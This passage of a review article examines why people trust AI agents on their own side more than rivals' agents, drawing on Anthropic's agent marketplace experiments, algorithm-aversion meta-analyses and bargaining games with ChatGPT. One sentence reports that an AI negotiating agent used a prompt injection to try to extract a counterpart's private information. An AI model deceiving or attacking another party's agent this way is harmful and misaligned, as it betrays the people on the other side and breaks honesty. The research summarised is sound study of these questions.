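# Why people trust AI agents on their own side and fear them on the other

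## What does it mean for an AI agent to be on someone's side?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts or makes decisions for someone rather than only giving advice. Many people seem happy to accept an agent that works for them but object to a similar one that works for a rival, a company or another country. The own-side gap is how far people accept an agent acting for them or their group, minus how far they accept a comparable agent acting for someone else. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each measured parts of this gap, mostly under other names. It matters to anyone who asks the public how AI systems should behave, because the answer may depend on whose agent the respondent has in mind.

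In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let 69 of its San Francisco employees sell each other their unwanted belongings through agents that ran on its Claude models, an experiment it describes in *Project Deal* (2026). Each employee spent under ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. One employee, Rowan, wanted a bike and an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. Another, Celine, had a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. Celine's agent asked for about $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they settled on $65.

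Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, varying which model each person got. Real goods changed hands based on only one of the runs. When Celine's agent ran on Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its strongest, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. That is an extreme example. Across the items that sold more than once, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, still a fair amount in a market where the median price was $12.

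### Three senses of "side"

Celine's agent was on her side in the sense that it served her interests. In law and economics, the person or body an agent acts for is called the principal. Most research on AI bargaining starts from this relationship. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an AI and have different information about what the product is worth. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models haggle over real consumer products, one for the buyer and one for the seller.

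An agent that works for someone may still serve them poorly. The Haiku agent had the same principal as the Opus agent, but it cost Celine $27. An agent also has to know what its principal wants, and it can learn only some of that from a short chat. In the San Francisco market, one agent bought the exact model of snowboard its principal already owned. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through agents after a five-minute conversation about their reading. Anthropic then compared how each agent and its principal ranked pairs of books. They agreed on 61% of the pairs, while chance would give 50%.

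"Side" can also mean the group to which the agent or its maker belongs. In this sense Rowan's agent and Celine's agent were on the same side, because one company made both and both worked for that company's staff. In one sale, an agent that an employee had told to buy itself a small present chose 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". People care about group membership too. Psychologists use the term intergroup bias for treating or judging members of one's own group (the ingroup) more favourably than outsiders (the outgroup). Someone with this bias might distrust a foreign company's assistant that serves them faithfully, and trust a domestic one that serves an advertiser.

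Another part of being on someone's side is control, meaning who can instruct, correct and stop the agent. Celine had little control. The employees shaped their agents' instructions beforehand, but nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents closed deals without asking. In two of the runs, Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell participants until they had completed their survey. Principals can also exercise control by setting limits in advance, as they do in Xie's model with a spending cap for the buying agent or a ceiling on discounts for the pricing agent. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has looked at having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and rules. According to the report, which rests on unnamed sources, the company is also weighing how often an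 agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation. Anthropic declined to comment.

The three senses lead to different answers in the bike sale, where the agents served opposing principals, belonged to one family, and answered to nobody in particular during the trading. The answers can differ just as much for ordinary products. A shop's chat assistant takes the customer's instructions, works for the shop, and may run on a model from a company in another country. People asked in a survey whether they would trust "an AI on your side" have to guess which sense is meant.

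Even when the principal is clear, there is a further choice about what the agent owes that principal. The alignment target of an AI system is what it is meant to be faithful to, for example its user's instructions, its user's interests, or the interests of everyone affected. The book market put two versions of this to the test. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, Colliander reports, and half had orders to see to it as well that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better for their principals by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. So the choice of target made little difference to the results in that market, though it could still matter a great deal to how people feel about the agent across the table. (Colleagues swapping summer reading are also about as friendly a set of counterparties as one could find.)

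### The opponent's lawyer

Suppose a survey finds that people give their own AI agent a trust score of 62 out of 100 and a rival's AI agent a score of 24. The 38-point gap may have nothing to do with their attitudes to AI.

People trust their own lawyer more than their opponent's, and they are right to. The opponent's lawyer may be more honest and more able, but is working for a result they will dislike. That is why people don't tell the opponent's lawyer the lowest sum they would accept. The same goes for the other team's scout or the seller's estate agent. This own-side gap in trust appears wherever representatives work for parties who want different things, so a survey that asked only about human representatives would find it too.

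The comparison with lawyers has limits, because lawyers answer to courts and professional bodies as well as to clients, which restricts how badly an opponent's lawyer can behave. *Project Swap*, Colliander notes, cites similar rules for other human agents. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. AI agents have nothing equivalent yet. Anthropic has reportedly been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Meanwhile, a rival's agent can do real damage. When Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, set up more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information through a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in what looks like ordinary text.

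So the gap could well be wider for AI agents than for human ones. To find out, researchers have to measure both.

### Four cells

The design that does this varies whether the representative is a human or an AI and whether it works for the respondent's side or the other side, which gives four combinations. The trust scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented only to show the arithmetic.

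| Invented trust scores | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own side | 70 | 62 |
| Rival's side | 40 | 24 |
| Own-side gap | 30 | 38 |

The gap is 30 points for humans and 38 for AI. People would show the first 30 points towards any representative, so the part specific to AI is the remainder:

(62 − 24) − (70 − 40) = 38 − 30 = 8 points

Statisticians call this an interaction, or a difference in differences. Calculating it across the rows gives the same result. Making the representative an AI lowers trust by 8 points on the respondent's own side (70 to 62) and by 16 on the rival's side (40 to 24), a difference of 8 points. The own-side drop is also 8 points, but only by coincidence.

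The conclusion would be different if the rival's AI had scored 32. People would still trust AI 8 points less than humans on either side, and they would still trust their own AI far more than the rival's. But the gap between the two sides would be 30 points for both humans and AI, so the AI-specific part of the gap would be zero.

A researcher who filled only two of the cells would report a different result depending on which two. The two AI cells would show a 38-point gap in trust in AI, nearly five times the part due to AI. The two own-side cells would show mild distrust of machines, and the two rival cells would show distrust twice as strong. A reader who compared these last two studies might think that they contradicted each other.

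Even with all four cells, chance can make the results hard to interpret. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and each cell holds 100 different people, the 38-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.5 points, so it is clearly real. The 8-point remainder combines four averages and has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 300 people per cell to detect a remainder of that size four times out of five. The bottom of the scale can also hide a real AI-specific difference. If the rival is so unpopular that its human representative already scores 5, an AI has hardly any room to score lower. Finally, the human and the AI need the same task, powers and instructions, because otherwise the comparison measures those differences too.

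Some real studies fill all four cells. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, put 81 students into teams of two humans and two robots, each competing against another such team in a price-guessing contest. The students rated their attitude to the other players from 1 (dislike) to 7 (like), giving human teammates an average of 6.20, robot teammates 5.64, human opponents 5.57 and robot opponents 5.32. The gap between teammates and opponents was therefore 0.63 for humans and 0.32 for robots, about half as large, whereas in the invented table the gap is wider for AI.

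This was one modest experiment, and the difference between the two gaps only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The difference also disappeared on another measure. When the students could assign unpleasant blasts of noise to the players, they favoured their own side about equally whether the players were humans or robots. The robots were also teammates with no principal, so the experiment tests "side" in the sense of group membership and is little evidence about an agent that bargains for one person against another. Still, a reader who saw only the two robot scores would have concluded that people favour robots on their own side, without learning that they favour humans on their own side at least as much.

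Most studies test only some combinations of agent (human or AI) and side (one's own or the other). For example, in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to judge eleven ways one participant might divide £10 with another. Half of the judges read that a person chose the split, and half that the person had delegated the choice to a large language model. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate, but eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when the model made them. The judges were not participants in the game, so the model was acting neither for them nor for an opponent. The experiment therefore compares humans with machines, but leaves open whether the same judges would have rated a model more favorably if it had been dividing the money for them.

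The bike market has the opposite gap. Every representative was an AI, so the results cannot show whether people are easier or harder on AI agents than on human brokers. Anthropic had participants rate the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 was balanced and either end meant the deal was unfair to one of the two parties. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. The ratings do suggest that people's reports about an agent may be a poor guide to how well it served them.

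To interpret any study of trust in "my AI" and "their AI", readers therefore need to know which of the four cells the researchers filled. If the human cells are missing, any representative, human or AI, might produce the same gap. If one of the sides is missing, the result is about machines in general, or about one side's machines, and the study can't show an own-side gap.

### Four candidate explanations

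Suppose a study does find an own-side gap. There are four main candidates for what produces it.

Four things could explain why people trust their own AI agent and fear a rival's. The first is conflicting interests: survey respondents know that a rival's agent is trying to gain something they would lose. The second is group loyalty, which leads people to favour their own team, party or country even when nothing is at stake. The third is distrust of machines, which might be stronger when someone else controls the machine. This includes algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. The fourth is question wording, because surveys may describe the two agents in different terms and so create part of the gap.

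The last of these explanations, a framing effect, is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question when the situation it describes stays the same. If people accept "an agent that bargains hard for its owner" but reject "an agent that squeezes the other party for its owner", that is framing, because both phrases can describe the same agent. But "an agent that bargains for you" and "an agent that bargains against you" describe different situations, so someone who answers those two differently has not necessarily been swayed by the words. Several of the explanations can also hold at once, even for a single respondent.

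## Do people distrust machines whoever they work for?

On average, people trust machines slightly less than humans, though they clearly prefer machines for some tasks. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found this in hundreds of experiments comparing reactions to a human and a machine in the same job. Few of these experiments tested whether it matters whom the machine works for, and almost none involved a rival, so they serve as a baseline for the own-side gap.

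Distrust of machines widens that gap only if it is stronger towards the rival's machine than towards one's own. So its average level matters less here than what makes it stronger or weaker.

### Before and after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in their 2015 paper of that name. In their first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real past applicants had done as students. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result each time. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Before making predictions for ten new applicants, everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for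 each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for participants betting on their own predictions. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither set of predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's own mistakes were larger, but seeing them did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

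Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant's predictions. It also happened in a task about airline traffic, where the humans' errors were nearly twice the model's. But many people still bet on the model after watching it perform. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest study, with 1,036 participants, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right. Within this group, 55% of those who had watched the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

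What about people who have seen no mistakes? Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them a second opinion of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, the rest that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, since the algorithm did nothing but average the guesses.) The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

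weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from humans, which they call algorithm appreciation. When people guessed someone's weight and were then given advice of 163 pounds, they moved an average of 45% of the way towards it if it came from "an algorithm", for example from 143 pounds to 152. They moved 30% of the way if it came from other people. The researchers found the same effect when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, and even when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Before seeing the results of the dating experiment, 119 academic researchers predicted the opposite.

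The two papers' results are compatible, although the papers are often set against each other. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. People seem to trust a machine a fair amount at first and lose that trust when they see it make a mistake. Professionals may be an exception. Seventy people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were worse than those of ordinary participants.

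In the betting studies, the machine was on the participants' side in that they would earn money if it was accurate. If the effect of visible mistakes carries over to AI agents, people should lose more trust in their own agent than in a rival's, because they watch their own at work and seldom see a rival's mistakes. This would narrow the gap in trust between the two, though neither team tested it.

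### What the averages show

Three teams have since pooled experiments of this kind in meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them. The scale here is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Negative values mean that people preferred the human. If trust scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, a d of −0.2 means that machines scored five points lower than humans on average.

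Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average effect of −0.21 over 440 comparisons with 76,142 participants. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found −0.15 over 287 comparisons. Both averages are small, and individual results vary widely. According to the statistical output that Zehnle and colleagues posted online, the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation).

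Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, tried to explain why results vary across studies. They sorted 442 comparisons, from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and individual treatment was unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred the human (d = −0.50).

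According to MIT Sloan, the first group includes predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, and the second includes therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the study, argues in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see what is distinct about them. Capability does not make up for a lack of personal treatment. Qin and colleagues report in their supplement that, with eight outliers removed, the average was −0.43 for tasks where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment, about as low as for tasks where AI seemed less capable.

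The sorting relies on coders' ratings of the tasks, so it doesn't show how capable the participants themselves thought the AI was. Even in the favourable group, Qin and colleagues put the likely range for a new study at −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could plausibly find mild aversion.

A medical result also fits the theory poorly. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a well-known set of experiments on resistance to medical AI. Patients preferred the human when both providers had the same track record, but preferred the AI when they knew it had done better, even though medicine is one of the most personal services. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern across all domains. The average was −0.53 when participants read that the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well, and −0.11 when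 it performed better, which is too close to zero to count as aversion. Most of the experiments in their analysis gave no information about performance.

### Labels, years and methods

Zehnle and colleagues also broke down their average by what the researchers called the machine, where it worked, and each study's publication date and method.

| Group of comparisons | Number | Average d |
|---|---|---|
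| Label: robot | 13 | −0.83 |
| Label: algorithm | 215 | −0.24 |
| Label: assistant | 98 | −0.22 |
| Label: system | 102 | −0.17 |
| Domain: transport | 7 | −0.80 |
| Domain: law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Domain: social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Domain: operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
| Published before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 |
| Published 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 |
| Published 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
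| Published 2020 or later | 300 | −0.12 |
| Each person judged only the human or only the AI | 393 | −0.19 |
| Each person judged both | 47 | −0.38 |

Zehnle and colleagues found that calling a machine an "algorithm", an "assistant" or a "system" makes almost no difference. People were more averse to a "robot", but that result comes from only 13 comparisons, and Qin and colleagues found the reverse, with people appreciating physical robots more than algorithms without a body. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Zehnle and colleagues, at least for travellers, who resist AI more when it has a body or closely resembles a human. In very embarrassing situations, however, travellers resist AI less or even prefer it, because a machine won't judge them. The disagreement about robots remains unresolved. Comparing studies of robots with studies of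 algorithms can't isolate the effect of the label, because the machines themselves differ too. That takes experiments that give the same system different names.

The fall in aversion over time looks more solid, and Li and colleagues found a similar trend. Aversion has fallen furthest in judgements of competence. In the most recent period, Zehnle and colleagues put the average for these judgements at 0.02 and the average for feelings at −0.17, so people no longer rate the machine as worse at the job but still like it a bit less. All this evidence is old by the standards of the technology. The newest study in Zehnle and colleagues' collection dates from 2023 and the newest in Qin's from 2022, so hardly anyone in these experiments had used an AI that could run errands or negotiate for them.

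The last two rows of the table show that aversion was twice as large when the same person judged both the human and the AI as when each person judged only one. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation when each person judged only one. Li and colleagues found no difference between the designs after adjusting for the other features of each study, so the effect may arise partly because researchers use different designs for different tasks. Still, a survey that measures an own-side gap by asking about "your AI" and "your opponent's AI" side by side prompts a comparison that respondents might not have made on their own.

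Zehnle and colleagues also argue that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their posted comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was slightly smaller when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but either difference could be due to chance. In field settings, aversion was, if anything, slightly larger.

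How an algorithm is presented can change people's baseline distrust of it by about as much as the average size of that distrust. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm produced the largest improvement, 0.55. The methods they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

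### Advice and action

Most of the classic experiments concern machines that predict or advise, but an AI agent acts. Li and colleagues coded every system in their collection as advisory if it only gave recommendations, or performative if it carried out decisions with little or no human intervention. With the other features of each study held constant, acceptance was 0.335 standard deviations lower for performative systems. They describe this as advisory AI being 9.36% more likely to be accepted. This means that if one person reacts to an advisory system and another to a performative one, the first will be the more accepting about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

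Zehnle and colleagues coded the studies differently and found a similar result. The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. The two collections draw on the same literature, so they are not fully independent, but the results suggest that most of the general aversion is to machines that make decisions.

Li and colleagues expected people to dislike performative AI because it takes away control and makes them feel replaceable. That may be right, but they found that systems that involved the user more during the task were no more acceptable than systems that involved the user less. People may want a veto, which taking part doesn't necessarily give them. The studies also compare different systems, many of them hiring tools and forecasting models, so they don't show how people's feelings about one assistant change as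 it gains more powers.

### Whose machine was it?

None of the three meta-analyses coded whose interests the AI served. Qin and colleagues looked at whether the AI had a body, the study's design, participants and publication date, and the country's unemployment rate. Zehnle and colleagues covered the AI's label, domain, autonomy, performance and human likeness, the stakes, and a dozen other features.

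Li and colleagues came closest, coding whether the outcome affected people other than the user and whether the setting was professional or consumer. They coded the setting partly because professionals tend to decide for others and consumers for themselves. A note from Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* suggests that this difference might explain why earlier findings conflict. Neither factor had a detectable effect on acceptance, though only 33 of the 287 comparisons involved effects on others. Both codes also record who bears the consequences, not whom the system is meant to serve. A doctor's diagnostic system and an opponent's negotiating agent both affect someone other than the user, but the first is meant to help that person and the second to gain an advantage over them.

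In many of the experiments, the machine clearly works for the participant, as in the betting studies, or the researchers don't say whom it works for. But Qin's meta-analysis includes more than a dozen studies on hiring, management, policing and government, where the AI works for an institution with power over the person it judges, along with studies of investment advice and clothing recommendations. None of the studies' titles mentions an AI that works for a competitor or an opponent.

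This mixture could distort the other findings. To introduce Qin's study, MIT asks readers to imagine an AI tool that accurately predicts the stocks they own, and then an AI that screens their job application for a company's HR department. In Qin's terms, only the second case calls for personal treatment. But the first AI also works for the reader and the second for the employer, so someone who welcomes the first and resents the second may be reacting to either difference. Findings about autonomy have the same problem, because an AI adviser usually advises the respondent, whereas a system that makes decisions about people often belongs to someone else. Whose side the AI is on can't explain the whole pattern, since people also prefer human therapists and doctors, who are supposed to be on the patient's side. It is unknown how much of the pattern it does explain.

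In the hiring studies, a human recruiter and an AI recruiter both work for the employer, so comparing them shows how much less people trust a machine than a human when both work for the other side. The betting studies compare a human with a machine on the participant's own side. Someone could go back through the published experiments, sort them by whom the human or machine worked for, and compare the drop in trust on each side. The result would be rough, because picking employees and predicting airline traffic differ in many other ways, and an employer is only partly an adversary.

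The finding about capability carries over least well to an AI that works for the other side. In the model that Li and colleagues fitted, the belief that the AI was better than a human at the task raised acceptance more than anything else did (0.475), and Qin and colleagues treat the same belief as necessary for any appreciation of AI. That makes sense when the AI works for the person answering, but when it works for the other party, its skill comes at that person's expense. In Anthropic's staff market, the extra money sellers made with a stronger model came from the buyers.

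## Do people use AI agents themselves and distrust other people's?

In experiments where people can use an AI themselves and also deal with other people's, they hand a good share of their own decisions to an AI, but are less trusting and less generous when an AI decides for someone else. These results suggest only weakly that people trust AI more on their own side, because researchers have measured the two sides differently, and the drop in trust towards other people's AI is not much larger than the general distrust of machines.

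### Five games with ChatGPT

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had about 2,900 people in Britain play five short two-player games for money. The other 650 or so of the study's 3,552 participants judged the results. In each game, ChatGPT could make one player's decision. That player still received the winnings, so ChatGPT was acting on a person's behalf.

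- **Trust game.** Both players start with 5 points. The sender can keep them all or send 2, which the experimenters triple to 6. The receiver then decides how many of the 6 to send back.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators earn 5 points each and two defectors earn 3 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 8 and the cooperator 1.
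- **Stag hunt.** Two cooperators earn 8 points each and two defectors 4 each. A lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector 5, so cooperating pays best as long as the other player does it too.
- **Coordination game.** Each player picks one of five planets. They earn 5 points each if they pick the same one and 2 each if they don't.
- **Ultimatum game.** The proposer offers the responder part of 10 points. The responder has named the lowest offer they would accept, and if the offer is below it, both get nothing.

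Dvorak and colleagues tested three delegation rules, each with and without personalisation, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the six versions. Under the first rule, ChatGPT took over with a probability of one half. Under the second, the player with AI support chose whether to delegate. Under both of these rules, the other player gave two answers, one in case the partner was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. The third rule allowed secret delegation, so the other player gave a single answer without knowing who would decide.

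Every participant played each game position first as the player with AI support and then as the player without it, and learned nothing about anyone else's choices while playing. The table shows how participants treated their partners when they knew who was deciding.

| Decision | Human partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: senders who trusted | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points sent back, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
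| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All the differences go in the same direction and are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not large. Trust fell by a Cohen's d of about 0.26 and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about 0.14, while the meta-analyses of general reactions to AI found averages of 0.15 and 0.21. Players also answered for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, and one of those meta-analyses found stronger aversion in studies that used this format.

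Some of these differences aren't about trust. A proposer who offers 4.53 points instead of 4.81 keeps more at another human's expense, because the person ChatGPT decides for gets the money. In a questionnaire afterwards, players rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, and this difference was larger (2.99 against 3.26).

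### Was the distrust justified?

Distrust of ChatGPT was partly justified. It sent back little in the trust game, so senders had reason to be wary of it, and it rarely picked the popular planet in the coordination game. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the ultimatum game it offered more than people did and accepted lower offers.

Players benefit when their opponent always cooperates. Dvorak and colleagues calculated that bringing in ChatGPT would raise players' average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and both roles of the ultimatum game. In the two cooperation games, most of the gain would go to the player without AI support. People were more suspicious of their partner's agent even where it benefited them.

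The human reactions did cost money. In an earlier version of the paper, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, estimated that if people treated each other the way they treated ChatGPT, they would earn about 6% less. (That version also gives slightly different rates from the published one: 73% for trust in humans, 57% for cooperation with them and 42% for secret delegation.)

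ChatGPT's generosity was observed in one early model, the free version of 30 January 2023, which the researchers asked to "pretend you are a person". Current agents can follow detailed instructions from the people they act for, so a rival's agent today might be much tougher. Familiarity may not change how people react, since nearly half of the players had used ChatGPT before and reacted no more mildly than the rest.

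### Delegating openly and in secret

Players with AI support delegated 38% of their decisions when the other player would know about it and 41% when the other player would not. The rates varied a lot between games. People delegated the decision whether to trust a stranger more than half of the time, but their move in the stag hunt only about a quarter of the time.

The 38% delegation rate may overstate players' enthusiasm for AI. Players had to write a short justification for every decision they made themselves and none for those they delegated, so some may have delegated to save typing. They also couldn't delegate to another person, so the rate doesn't show whether they preferred AI to a human delegate. They still made 62% of the decisions themselves, so the claim that people use AI agents holds for many decisions but not most.

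Hiding whether a player had delegated to ChatGPT affected the other player more than the one delegating. Players who couldn't tell whether they faced a human or ChatGPT treated their partner just as well as they treated a known human, even though they expected others to delegate and others did delegate four decisions in ten. People seem to treat a partner worse only when they know that an AI is involved.

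This gives anyone with an agent a reason to hide it, and a few players seem to have seen that, since delegation rose three points when it was secret. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules such as those in the EU's AI Act could backfire unless something else, such as independent testing, raises trust. However, hiding an agent is easier in a game than in conversation. People judging the results could not reliably tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. Once they also saw the written justifications, they did better than chance in four of the five games.

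Personalising ChatGPT didn't make players trust it more or delegate to it more often. In half of the versions, players answered seven questions about themselves before they learned the rules, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, selfishness or altruism. ChatGPT then received instructions to act like a person with those preferences. Players thought a personalised ChatGPT resembled its principal more (1.94 against 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 4), but even 1.94 is just below the neutral point. If people don't believe an agent speaks for its principal, they may show it little of the goodwill they would show the principal. But this personalisation was basic, and a better one might work.

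### Is that an own-side gap?

The same people played both roles in this experiment, which is an advantage over comparing users with non-users. But the players who delegated may not be the ones who distrusted other people's agents. Suppose some players were happy to delegate and trusted everyone's AI, while others never delegated and distrusted every AI, including their own. On average, the group would then delegate often and show reduced trust in other people's agents, even though no one favoured their own side. Dvorak and colleagues found that players who considered AI trustworthy reacted less negatively to it, which at least partly fits this explanation.

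The measurements for the two sides also can't be compared directly. Dvorak and colleagues have data in all four cells, since the partner was either a human or ChatGPT, and on their own side players chose between themselves and ChatGPT. But the data for the partner's side are rates of trust and cooperation, while the data for the player's own side are rates of delegation, so subtracting 38% delegation from 62% trust gives a meaningless number. The experiment measures how much less people trust a machine than a human on the other side, but it has no matching figure for their own side.

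### Does it matter that there is a person behind the AI?

If people resent an agent because it serves an opponent, they should react differently to an AI that serves nobody. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three bargained over 12 points, and any two members could close a deal that left the third with nothing. The points lost value every second, and each group played ten rounds.

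The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Some players read that the AIs were independent agents, and others read that a player might have delegated to an AI. Every player was actually human, and none knew which label their opponents saw for them. Because no AI was bargaining, any difference in earnings came from the label.

In groups with both labels, players whom the others took for AI earned about 18% less than those taken for human, £0.73 a round against £0.88. Players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The "AIs" were also left out of the final deal slightly more often, but about 70% of the earnings gap came from smaller shares in deals that included them. The gap didn't shrink reliably over the ten rounds, although players had time to notice that the "AI" bargained like anyone else. Only 9% said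 afterwards that they had doubted the labels.

The penalty against the AI was £0.160 a round when it was supposedly independent and £0.148 when it supposedly represented a person. Godazgar and colleagues had predicted that representing a person would reduce the penalty. They found little sign of this, though they can't rule out that it cuts the penalty in half. They cite other bargaining experiments in which people treated an AI better once they understood that a human would receive its earnings, and some in which the penalty shrank or disappeared when the AI played fair. The question is still open, but in this experiment people seem to have objected more to the AI itself than to its working for someone else.

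The human and AI opponents both wanted a larger share of the same 12 points, so conflicting interests can't explain the difference between them. Nobody had an agent of their own, so the study has no data on how people respond to a human or AI agent on their own side.

Dvorak and colleagues' results support this, since players reacted badly to ChatGPT even when chance had put it in charge. They reacted somewhat more strongly when their partner had chosen to delegate. On a 0-to-1 index combining all the games, players' choices scored 0.04 lower towards ChatGPT than towards a human when chance decided, and 0.08 lower when the partner did. Half of the increase came from better treatment of partners who could have delegated but didn't. These shifts are small, and the difference in players' generosity to ChatGPT between the two situations could have been random variation.

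### What people think an agent may do

Niszczota and Antoniou asked British judges to rate how socially appropriate different splits of £10 were, on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. The judges gave most splits lower ratings when an AI made them. They earned an extra 50 pence if their rating of one randomly chosen split matched the most common answer among people who had read the same version. This gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion, so the lower ratings may partly reflect a belief that other people disapprove of AI.

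On ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the AI was rated about 0.2 points lower for an even split and for giving away £4. The ratings did not reliably differ for giving away £8 or more.

The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They rated an AI's rejection on behalf of its principal about the same as a human's, whether the offer was stingy or generous. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to deny an AI the right to turn down a human's offer, on the theory that people see machines as tools and not as enforcers of fairness.

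When the offer came from an AI instead of a human, judges found it no more acceptable to reject a mean offer but, surprisingly, more acceptable to reject a generous one. For an offer of 8 out of 10, the difference was 0.15. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that an AI that gives away 8 out of 10 is being unfair to the person it works for. If they are right, even people with no stake in the outcome expect an agent to look after the person it works for. The judges were outsiders, as in the first experiment, so we can't use the results to compare how people judge their own side's AI and the other side's.

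Judgements of this kind don't always match behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a repeated ultimatum game in which players rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when the offers came from an AI. This is nearly the opposite of what Niszczota and Antoniou's judges considered appropriate.

### Penalties for using AI

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to punish someone for using AI. They first had a group of workers count emojis in five crowded grids, at 20 pence for each correct answer. Most of the workers could press a button to see the answer Google's Gemini had given, which was always right. Then 491 other people, a representative British sample, received 40 pence each and could spend some of it to destroy the earnings of workers who had got everything right. Each penny they spent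 destroyed five pence of a worker's earnings, and they gained nothing from it.

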